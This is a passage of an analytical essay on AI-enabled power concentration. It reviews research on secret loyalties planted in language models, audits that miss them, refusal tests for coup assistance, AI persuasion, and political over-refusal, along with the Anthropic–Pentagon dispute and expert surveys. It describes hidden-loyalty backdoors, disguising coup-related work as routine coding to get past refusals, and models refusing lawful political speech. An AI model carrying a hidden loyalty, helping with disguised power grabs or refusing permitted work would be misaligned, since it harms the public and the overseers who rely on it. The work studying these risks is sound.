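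Sharing power lets people with different values trade, but it also lets them threaten one another. Someone who doesn't care about animals might threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them to extort resources from someone who does. *Convergence and Compromise* warns that carrying out even a small share of such threats could destroy much of the future's value. A ruler with no rivals would have nobody to bargain with, so this risk is a point in favour of concentration, though people seldom mention it.

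### Whether concentration would make the world safer

The more familiar argument for concentration is that it could prevent other disasters. AI companies are tempted to skimp on safety when rivals are close behind, so a developer without rivals could be more careful, which might reduce the risk of AI takeover. A single world power would have no other great power to fight. Terrorists would also find it much harder to obtain the most dangerous technology if only one actor had it.

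The argument about weapons seems the strongest to me. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that ten billion drones the size of large beetles, more than one for every person alive, would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. A commenter under Hadshar's post argued that future weapons could be so cheap that the usual protections would fail. Defences would have to work against every new weapon, deterrence would become unreliable with many armed actors, and restricting materials might require watching every laboratory on Earth. Somebody would therefore have to stop the most powerful AI from spreading, and would need a great deal of power to do it.

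Hadshar agreed that some concentration is probably necessary, and possibly a lot, though she was unsure. The commenter proposed having few powerful AI systems but spreading political control over them widely, for instance by letting a legislature vote on their priorities. Even if stopping the spread of weapons requires concentrated technology, a handful of people don't have to make all the decisions. The danger is that whoever runs the systems might stop listening to the legislature.

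The 80,000 Hours profile replies that regulation, international agreements and technical progress could also reduce these risks, without a dictatorship. It adds that the struggle to become the only power could be very dangerous, because the losers would lose everything. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a country that was falling behind might attack its rival while it still could. So although a single power might end great-power war, the struggle to become that power might first make such a war more likely. Overall, the profile finds it unclear whether concentrating power would reduce or increase the other risks from AI.

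Accepting human dictatorship to avoid AI takeover also makes sense only if the dictatorship would be better than the takeover. Davidson leans towards thinking it would be worse. He argues that AI developers reward their systems for being honest and kind, while evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty. But the comparison should be between the AI systems and people that would actually take over, and these are probably worse than average. If an AI system seized power, that would suggest its developers had failed badly, but perhaps only in teaching it not to seize power, and it might still have fairly good aims. A human who seized power might be sadistic or vengeful, which Davidson considers less likely in an AI system.

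Davidson himself cautions that developers increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward success instead of kindness, and that the resulting systems might use the future for something humans would find worthless. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* reported that several people had considered the question before and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. I would not put much weight on Davidson's conclusion, because good behaviour by chatbots in early 2025 is weak evidence about far more capable systems. But his argument does show that human rule is not obviously the safer choice.

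### How the moral view changes the rest

Someone who mainly fears a future built on one person's peculiar values should see an enormous difference between one ruler and several thousand, because several thousand people could trade, argue and pool their money. A lone ruler would probably have to seize power, so on this view power grabs are the most important route to extreme power concentration. Hadshar adds that the best time to intervene might still be early, when a future power grab looks more like a gradual erosion of checks and balances.

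For someone who mainly objects to political exclusion, the number of rulers hardly matters. In a world of eight billion people, rule by one person and rule by 5,000 both exclude more than 99.9999% of humanity. On this view, rule by thousands is also a catastrophe, and economic forces that could produce it deserve as much attention as coups. Rule by AI systems would exclude everyone, so this objection gives little reason to treat it as a separate problem.

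The moral view also affects how long the concentration has to last to matter. Anyone who worries about tyranny would say the Khmer Rouge's rule mattered, though it lasted less than four years. But compared with the whole future, a ten-year world dictatorship would be a tiny loss unless the dictator made decisions that outlasted him, such as how to divide up space. This difference may explain much of the disagreement about whether a definition should require entrenchment.

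Concern about the long-term future could also lead people to seek power for themselves, if they believe that almost nobody else's values would produce a good future. *Convergence and Compromise* argues that for most people this would achieve very little. Someone with a billionth of the world's power who multiplied it a hundredfold would still have almost none, and could do more good by assuming that people's values might converge and working to improve everyone's prospects. But the paper makes an exception for anyone who can multiply their power enormously, and the head of a leading AI company might be able to do so.

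Hadshar relies on common sense, which doesn't commit her to any of these views. That suits a broad introduction, since readers with very different values can accept it. But it gives her no moral reason to rank one route above another, so she has to compare them mainly by how likely they are and how much anyone can do about them.

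## What tests of AI models and events of 2025 and 2026 show

Testing some of the premises behind the routes makes it easier to compare how likely the routes are. Researchers can give a model a secret loyalty and see whether auditors notice, ask AI systems to help with bids for power, and measure how far a chatbot changes people's opinions, though no experiment can show whether a company head will take over a country. Most of these tests date from 2025 and 2026, when the US government and a leading AI company also fought openly over who sets the limits on military AI.

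### Hidden loyalties

The argument about secret loyalties holds only if they can be created and are hard to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave three sizes of an openly available model a hidden loyalty to one politician. The models behaved like normal assistants unless a user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician. The models encouraged the user to act in about 70% of 200 such test conversations, but at most once in 100 conversations about a different politician.

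Auditors who could only prompt the models found nothing when they knew just that a secret loyalty might exist, or when they knew what triggered it but not whom it served. When they knew the name of the politician it served, the best technique succeeded in five of 30 attempts. This result may be the most relevant, because a real auditor could test a list of likely beneficiaries, starting with the company's chief executive and the head of state.

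The loyalty was easier to find in the training data. An AI monitor could pick out suspicious examples even when they made up a small share of the data, though it became less precise as the share fell. But auditors would need access to the data, and an executive who had installed a loyalty would try to prevent that.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had more success with a wider range of targets. They built 56 versions of a larger model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator chatted with each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right 35.5% of the time, or 58% with the best additional tool. But results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model, and the average success rate for the hardest type of training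 was only 22%.

The two sets of results are compatible, because several of the *AuditBench* behaviours appear in ordinary conversation, while Lamerton and Roger's loyalty appears only in rare circumstances. The *AuditBench* investigator was also a small model from 2025, and better auditors exist. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective.

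Both experiments support the premise that someone can build a loyalty into a model and that auditors who can only talk to the model may miss the loyalty. The coup argument needs the flexible, spy-like kind of loyalty, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls it an open question whether current methods can produce that kind. Neither experiment tested whether a loyalty would pass from one generation of AI to the next.

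A publicly released model has already shown behaviour that resembles loyalty to its owner. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. The behaviour was easy to spot, so it is weak evidence about loyalties that are deliberately hidden, but it suggests that a model can come to favour its owner without anyone planning it.

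### Whether models refuse to help with bids for power

Coups have depended on people who could refuse to take part. Replacing those people with AI would not remove this check if AI systems refused illegitimate orders as often as people do. In *The Dictatorship Eval* (March 2026), the political scientist Andrew Hall gave five leading models 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarians, including one in which the user wanted a system to disrupt protests and identify the organisers by their faces. Claude and ChatGPT resisted every direct request and Gemini resisted most of them, but Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80%.

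All five models complied almost every time when the request looked like routine programming and only the surrounding code revealed its purpose. This is the more worrying result, because large projects consist mostly of small tasks. A plotter could assign those tasks to AI models without revealing what they were for, just as most Manhattan Project workers did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb.

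Martorell and colleagues tested 24 models, half of them American and half Chinese, on 576 requests that were mostly less sinister. The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power without reducing anyone else's, 14.5% of requests to reduce someone else's power, and 23.6% of requests to take power from someone. In this last group, they refused 13.8% of requests aimed at an individual and 41.3% of those aimed at a whole society.

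The models were more careful when more people stood to lose, but they gave at least some help with over half of the requests to take power from a society. This is less alarming than it sounds because the requests did not specify any means, and some means are legitimate, such as winning an election. The researchers also switched off the models' ability to reason before answering, which may have affected the results.

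The differences between models matter more than the averages, because someone planning a coup needs only one capable model that will cooperate. Overall refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35%. The models did refuse more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent, which could be a useful safeguard if AI systems come to take most of their instructions from one another.

None of this shows much about a company head, who could have the model retrained or use a private version with no restrictions. Hall says his test cannot detect either. Refusals protect better against a head of state who has to buy AI from someone else, provided every capable supplier keeps them in place.

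Refusals could even help a ruler who had already seized power. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) point out in *Blind Refusal* that models trained for safety routinely refuse to help people get around rules, including those imposed by an illegitimate authority. A model that would refuse to help plan a coup might therefore also refuse to help people resist the government installed by one.

### How persuasive AI is

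*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study led partly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested one part of the epistemic argument, persuasion. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. One version of GPT-4o moved people's opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. In a follow-up to one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month.

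The study also examined whether persuasive AI would concentrate power. If larger models were far more persuasive, whoever controlled the largest ones would have a big advantage. But ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. Training a model specifically to persuade could matter more. It raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial one.

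This suggests that many people will have access to persuasive AI, which makes it less likely that one group will monopolise it. Public understanding may still suffer, because the techniques that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Refusals by the models are unlikely to help much. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an August 2025 experiment in which four leading chatbots accepted every political persuasion task that the researchers assigned.

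People in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, which a company trying to influence its users could not count on. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. Others used a normal chatbot, and some of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

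| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support in an imagined vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The hidden persuasion failed mainly because the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service, 40% of the people in that group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. A chatbot that forces a subject into conversations is easy to notice, as when Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments in May 2025.

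Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, and their study is good evidence against the idea that a company could covertly change its users' minds on any topic. But they also ran a smaller test that fits the epistemic argument better. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. Attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and more than half of the shift remained three weeks later.

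If two AI companies wanted to merge, as in the 80,000 Hours scenario, people would ask their AI advisers about the merger because it was in the news, so a biased adviser would not need to bring it up. Hidden persuasion therefore seems most dangerous on subjects people already ask about, which would probably include a struggle over power. None of the experiments specifically tested judges or journalists, the groups that especially concern Hadshar.

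### What models will not discuss

A model can also limit what people know or do by refusing to help them. In 2026, for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked ten commercial models to write criticism of governments and leaders around the world. On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about countries with restrictive governments and 14% of those about countries with more permissive ones. The Board ran the models mostly on computers in the United States, so people in free countries could encounter the same refusals.

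Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested what makes models refuse requests. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China than when it was a foreign or fictional place. Their refusals also depended more on whether a request involved organising people than on whether it criticised the government, and they often refused to help with rallies supporting the government.

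This matches earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that officials tolerate a lot of criticism but suppress posts that could bring people together. It also roughly fits the epistemic argument, since people have to act together to stop a concentration of power. But Liu and colleagues can't tell whether regulation caused the pattern. In their broader comparison, Chinese models seemed less likely than American ones to help with political requests in particular, but the gap was not statistically significant and disappeared when they left out two of the American models.

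Refusals are harder for outsiders to monitor than ordinary censorship, because researchers can count deleted posts but only the user sees a refusal. But this kind of control is weak wherever several independent companies compete, since people can switch to another model.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

The clearest real conflict over AI and state power was a contract dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic accepted all lawful national security uses of its models except two: mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, describes what followed.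 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on February 26. In early March, Hegseth formally declared Anthropic's products a supply chain risk, and the department ordered their removal within 180 days.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that it refused because current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and because mass domestic surveillance would violate fundamental rights. The first objection would no longer apply if the technology became reliable enough, and an automated army would then be most useful to someone seizing power.

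Courts have ruled differently on the government's measures against Anthropic. On August 27, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). On September 25, in a separate case under a different law, an appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

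Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" for the risks of power concentration. It most supports the worry that a head of state could use AI to seize power. The government insisted that Anthropic remove its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, two technologies that could make a ruler less dependent on human cooperation. It then punished Anthropic for refusing, and within hours Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, had made its own deal with the Pentagon. Hadshar had named this kind of failure to coordinate among AI companies as one thing that could let a head of state seize power. But the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, and wanting fewer restrictions from a contractor is very different from planning a coup. OpenAI's deal also does not in itself show that OpenAI gave up similar limits.

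The government saw Anthropic as the threat. Hegseth, quoted by Hall, accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Anthropic replied in March that operational decisions belonged to the military and that its exceptions covered only broad areas of use. In Lin's court, government lawyers argued that AI models are so large and opaque that the department cannot evaluate them as it would physical equipment. This is also a central premise of the argument about secret loyalties. Lin found no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, but her finding does not make other companies' models easier to check.

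The economic account fits this dispute less well. It predicts that governments will come to serve the AI companies, but in this case a government blacklisted one of the leading companies and could turn to a competitor. That is only mild evidence against the account, which is mainly about a future in which those companies supply most of the government's revenue. The epistemic account explains even less of the dispute, since the two sides argued in public and in court. But if companies conclude that criticising the government is too damaging to them, the public may not hear about the next dispute.

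The episode suggests that a state can currently coerce an AI company much more easily than the reverse. This gives some support to those who worry more about a head of state seizing power than a company head doing so, but it is weak evidence that either will try.

Soldiers and officials are still necessary. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, advanced models serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support targeting in real operations. Most of this work appears to assist people who could still refuse an order. The same systems could make it easier to do without them later, so how armies adopt AI now is relevant to every version of the argument that AI could help someone seize power.

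### Who gets to use the strongest models

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued in October that the government had in practice created a licensing system for AI models.

The episode shows that a government can quickly cut off the public's access to leading models. On the seizure account, this power is dangerous if officials can keep using a model they have denied to everyone else. It could also stop a company from releasing a model that would help a terrorist or a plotter. As in the contract dispute, the state was the stronger party, which is unexpected on the economic account. On the epistemic account, the main worry would be secrecy about how officials decide which models people may use. The withdrawal lasted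 less than three weeks, which is too short to support one account over the others.

In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies' strongest internal models were not safe to release. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

This episode bears on the premise that a few people might have exclusive access to the best AI. In the coup argument, executives hold models back to gain an advantage, but here employees were considering the same step for safety reasons. The episode is also relevant to the economic account, because a company could use an unreleased model in its own business and pull ahead of its customers. It raises an epistemic problem too, since outsiders who could not use the strongest models would find it harder to know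 what those models could do. The reports describe a debate rather than a decision, so they make exclusive access more plausible but don't show that it will last or that anyone will abuse it.

### What the companies say

AI companies acknowledge the risk. In January 2026, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appearing around 2027. One of the five dangers he listed was that a dictator or a "rogue corporate actor" might control this country and use it to dominate the world. He listed separately the dangers that the AI systems might have hostile aims and that their economic success might cause mass unemployment or radically concentrate wealth.

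Amodei's list therefore separates seizure of power by humans, AI takeover and economic concentration, much as Hadshar does, but has no separate heading for epistemic interference. He stresses that he is uncertain, and thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively. He also wants any government rules to be as simple and limited as possible. He heads a leading AI company, so he has an obvious interest in how people see these dangers, but naming companies among the possible culprits does not obviously serve that interest.

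In its published constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, Anthropic argues, much as Hadshar does, that AI could remove the need for many people's cooperation. It therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate concentrations of power, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Martorell and colleagues summarise a related OpenAI policy as saying that the company's models should not erode civic participation.

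These statements show that concern about the risk extends well beyond a few researchers, but they are much weaker evidence that the companies have solved the problem. The constitution depends on a judgement about which uses of power are legitimate, and the Pentagon dispute shows that a company and an elected government can disagree sharply about that. In Hall's test, Claude resisted every direct request but helped with almost all of the disguised programming tasks. Hall could test only the public version, so his results don't show how an internal model would respond to one of the company's own executives.

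## What surveys of experts show

Two large surveys are a better guide to what experts in general believe than the companies' statements. In late 2025, specialists in AI risk rated the severity of 24 dangers. Several thousand AI researchers wrote down their biggest worry about AI in a 2024 survey.

### How the Delphi study worked

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, a way of pooling expert judgement that the American research institute RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously and explain their answers. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, and the experts answer again. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to famous colleagues. Repeating the questions clears up disagreements caused only by different readings of a question.

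The study had three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. Each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Almost half worked at universities, and only nine said they worked for a leading AI company. They answered before the current version of the 80,000 Hours profile came out in December and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

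The 24 risks came from *The AI risk repository*, whose "power centralization" category includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. Experts only rated the severity of risks they claimed to know about, and 80 claimed expertise in power centralization.

Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as usual, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. The mean severity is the average level, weighted by the points. An expert who gave 50 points to level 3 and 50 to level 4 would have a mean severity of 3.5, close to the panel's 3.47 for power centralization. Level 3 includes systematic voter suppression, and level 4 includes an authoritarian takeover.

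### How serious the experts thought it was

These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
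| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | Between 5% and 10% |

The panel clearly thought power centralization was serious, but its exact rank means little because only 0.05 points separate the five severity scores and their intervals overlap heavily.

Even assuming pragmatic efforts, power centralization was one of only five risks that experts gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. One expert called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often in the best position to capture its benefits. But the researchers deliberately kept their description of these efforts vague, so experts may have imagined very different policies. One wrote that pragmatic measures target safety rather than competition, and another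 wrote that only regulation on an unprecedented scale would be enough. The fall from 18% to 11% is therefore weak evidence of whether any particular policy would work.

These percentages are hard to treat as forecasts. Even with pragmatic efforts, the panel gave each of the 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Either the experts were too pessimistic or the threshold for a catastrophe was too low, and there is some evidence for both. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that worried people may be more likely to volunteer for such a survey.

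An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or brought "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, told experts to use the highest severity level that applied if several kinds of harm were possible. But $100 billion is only about a seventh of Walmart's annual revenue. One expert pointed out that losses would reach that amount if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, even if society as a whole was flourishing. Saeri and colleagues accept that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in seriousness to 100 million deaths than to one million.

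The panel's 18% estimate covers large financial losses and other harms as well as a few people gaining lasting control, so its estimate for lasting control alone could be far lower.

### How many experts made it a priority

Saeri and colleagues also asked the whole panel, whatever their expertise, to choose up to three risks that most concerned them over the next five years. Power centralization appeared in 23.5% of the answers, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. That is almost twice the 12.5% expected if everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random.

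This result helps check the severity ratings. The 80 people who claimed expertise in power centralization may have taken up the subject because they already feared it, whereas everyone surveyed could answer this question. But more than three-quarters of the experts left power centralization out of their top three. A few people answering differently could also have moved it out of second place, since the risks tied for fourth were only about two percentage points behind.

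### How far the experts agreed

Because people can disagree widely even when their average answer is moderate, Saeri and colleagues counted a result as consensus only if at least 90% of answers on a five-point scale were within one point of the median (the middle answer) and more than 60% were exactly on it. With 80 answers, that would mean at least 72 within a point of the median, including at least 49 on it. The paper's supplement gives the second threshold as 50%.

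The researchers applied this rule only to questions about who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it. The experts reached consensus that AI users are extremely vulnerable to power centralization. This is agreement about who would suffer, which experts could share even if some feared a coup and others a monopoly.

Across nearly all the risks, the experts gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This is awkward for power centralization, because Davidson and his colleagues worry most about company heads and heads of state. The researchers defined responsibility as a combination of an actor's duty to address a risk, its ability to do so, and its part in causing the harm. An expert could therefore have given AI developers the top score for being likely to prevent the harm or for being likely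 to cause it.

Saeri and colleagues did not apply the consensus rule to severity, because each expert gave a set of probabilities instead of a single answer. But the interval around the 18% average allows a rough estimate of how much the experts differed. It is 12.7 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points (12.7 ÷ 3.92). If all 80 experts answered, the standard deviation of their estimates was about 3.2 × √80, or 29 points.

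That is a very wide spread around an average of 18%. Because probabilities can't be negative, many experts must have answered well below the average and a minority far above it. For example, if four-fifths had said 5% and the rest 70%, the average would be 18% and the standard deviation 26 points. It is quite possible that hardly any expert put the chance near 18%.

This fits the results of the whole study, in which Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophe was. They list power centralization among the risks with more disagreement, which they attribute to having few past cases to go on. These differences remained after three rounds of discussion. Some experts changed their scores after reading other people's reasons, while others explained why they were keeping an unusual answer.

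### What the experts had in mind

The study's supplement includes five written comments on power centralization, each from an anonymous expert:

- Three companies might gather enormous amounts of data and sell it to a government, which would use it for surveillance. Or people might hand over more and more decisions to AI tools that two companies own.
- The ten largest companies in the S&P 500 stock index, which are now mainly AI companies, make up 38% of its value.
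- Poorer countries could fall further behind countries with better AI infrastructure.
- AI companies could become so rich that they buy up property and other physical assets, which ordinary people would experience as a cost-of-living crisis.
- Large AI companies could force start-ups to close or sell cheaply, wiping out between $100 million and $10 billion.

Most of these comments are about wealth and markets. None mentions a coup, a secret loyalty or an automated army, and only the one about surveillance and delegated decisions comes close to the dangers Hadshar describes. The expert who wrote about start-ups was explaining the chance of "severe" harm, the same level as an authoritarian takeover.

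The panel's make-up may explain some of this. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, it included risk managers from financial services and other large companies, as well as professors, policymakers and staff of government AI safety institutes. People who work in finance may think of concentration as market concentration.

Some of the 80 experts may still have been thinking about coups. The researchers chose the five comments partly to reflect common patterns, but so few comments cannot cover everything the experts believed.

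Experts could also have expressed the same fears under other headings. Someone who feared a robot army might have put it under weapons. MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, lists "centralizing power" as one way dangerous AI capabilities could cause mass harm. One expert gave the loss of human agency a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, partly because of "gradual disempowerment and value lock-in". Another, writing about disinformation, said that whoever controlled people's AI companions could steer a whole country's emotions and gain voting power in democracies.

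Including inequality therefore inflates the study's measure of concern about extreme power concentration, while counting some relevant fears elsewhere lowers it. The published results don't show which effect is larger.

### What AI researchers raise without prompting

A list of 24 risks can remind people of dangers they would not have raised themselves. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by asking an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In June and July 2024, a team at University College London invited almost 100,000 researchers who had recently published papers on AI to take the survey. The team analysed responses from 4,260 of them, about 4%, and 3,718 of these answered the open question.

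The researchers sorted the answers into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. About 145 people, or 3.9%, mentioned power concentration, which the team defined as control of AI by a few dominant actors. Slightly fewer mentioned existential risk (3.4%), but far more mentioned malicious use (10.6%), misinformation (8.8%) or jobs (7.1%). Inequality was a separate category, which 3.8% mentioned, and only 1% mentioned disempowerment.

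The 3.9% in the London survey is much lower than the 23.5% in the Delphi study partly because the researchers asked differently. The Delphi experts could make up to three choices each, and if they all made three, power centralization received about 7.8% of the choices. That category also included inequality, and in the London survey power concentration and inequality together account for up to 7.7% of the answers. The two figures are this close partly by luck, since only one group chose from a list, and the London respondents were mostly people who build or study AI rather than specialists in its risks. Still, this comparison makes the raw percentages poor evidence that specialists are much more worried about power concentration than other researchers.

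The London figures also depend on how the team read the answers. Ananya Karanam, who sorted most of them by hand, writes that subjective judgement shaped the categories. Many people mentioned misuse, but few made clear who would misuse AI or with what intent. One answer under malicious use named armed forces and "profit-hungry corporations", so that category probably includes some fears about powerful people too.

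The respondents answered before *Gradual Disempowerment*, *The Intelligence Curse* and *AI-Enabled Coups* were published, so they could not have taken their ideas from any of these. A concern can also be widespread even if few people rank it as their greatest worry. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked directly, a majority agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research.

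### The question the two surveys left out

The 2023 *Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, an earlier survey of 2,778 AI researchers, came closer to covering the routes to concentrated power. More than half of respondents thought that authoritarian control of populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and more than half thought the same about worsening inequality. But they judged each scenario separately, so their answers don't show which they considered more likely to leave a small group in charge. The survey's best-known question combined human extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so the answers don't distinguish extinction from rule by a few people.

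Neither the Delphi study nor the London survey asked experts how a small group would be most likely to gain lasting, unchecked control, whether through power grabs, economic forces or epistemic interference. Neither study asked who the rulers would be or how few of them there would have to be.

Many experts are therefore worried about power concentration, but the surveys cannot show whether they share a framework for thinking about it. If two people chose the same category, one might have been imagining a dictator with an obedient army and the other a rise in the price of housing.

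## How long the subject has been studied, and why so few people work on it

In the Delphi study, 80 experts claimed expertise in power centralization, which is probably more people than work on extreme power concentration worldwide. 80,000 Hours knew of only "a few dozen people" at a handful of organisations trying to reduce the risk, and even fewer who did so full-time. The two numbers are compatible because the Delphi category also covered monopolies and inequality, which people have studied for more than a century. People have also studied extreme power concentration for longer than it might seem, but until 2024 hardly anyone made it their main subject.

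### Warnings before 2024

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described the basic worry in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He thought the machines of his day were helpless by themselves, but he feared that a person or group would use them to "increase their control over the rest of the human race".

Half a century later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom included a repressive world regime among the threats to humanity's future in *Existential Risks* (2002). *What is a Singleton?* (2006) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government or an AI system. Bostrom thought a singleton might be good or bad, since it could prevent wars and arms races but could also oppress people. *Superintelligence* (2014) describes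 how the leading AI project might get far enough ahead to form one, but most of the book is about AI systems whose aims differ from their makers'.

The economist Bryan Caplan asked in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) why totalitarian regimes had not lasted. One reason was that less committed leaders replaced Stalin and Mao when they died. Another was that freer and richer countries existed for comparison. He worried that life-extending medicine could remove the first weakness and a world government the second. He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. Hadshar's reasons for expecting entrenchment are very similar, except that they involve AI preserving the dictator's values rather than medicine extending the dictator's life.

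People at the leading AI companies were thinking about this too. In a September 2017 email, later made public through a lawsuit, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk that one of OpenAI's goals was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and objected that the structure Musk wanted would let Musk become the dictator. OpenAI's April 2018 charter committed it to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but did not define "unduly".

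*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gave the technical argument that AI could keep an institution's goals fixed. Human institutions drift from their goals because people forget, die and change their minds. But a computer can store an AI system's goals exactly, keep copies in many places and correct any errors. If the AI systems running an institution began to drift, their owners could compare them with an original copy. The three researchers concluded that such an institution could probably pursue the same goals for millions of years. Finnveden later co-wrote the 2025 paper on coups.

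By 2022 writers had a decent account of why concentrated power might last, but had said much less about how a particular executive or president would get it. Most of them also treated rule by a few people as one danger among several.

### Research on the power of technology companies

People who study corporate power have good reason to object to calling this subject new. In 1890, Senator John Sherman defended what became America's first antitrust law by arguing that a country with no king in politics should not accept one over the production and sale of necessities. In *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017), Lina Khan argued that low prices can hide a platform's growing power over the businesses that depend on it.

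The AI Now Institute, a research group founded in 2017, applied this thinking to AI well before most of the work on coups. In an April 2023 report, its directors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, pointed to three advantages of the largest technology companies: the most data, the most computing power, and the ability to present themselves to governments as national assets in the competition with China. The institute's *Artificial Power* (2025) repeats the 2023 report's claim that AI is fundamentally about concentrating power in these companies' hands. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, which works towards measuring such power, adds that the same few companies can shape what the public hears about AI and face almost no transparency requirements.

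On this account, the subject is old and only the extreme version is new. The account also has the advantage of describing concentration that has already happened, such as a few firms' dominance of cloud computing, so it doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

Some of these critics think the debate about AI safety distracts from who owns AI. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, argues that two apparently contradictory letters from the AI industry point towards the same future. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of funding for AI safety depends on two stock market listings. If some of that money goes to research on power concentration, the success of AI companies would partly fund the people studying whether an AI company might take over. That wouldn't make their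 work wrong, but it is a reason to want other funders as well.

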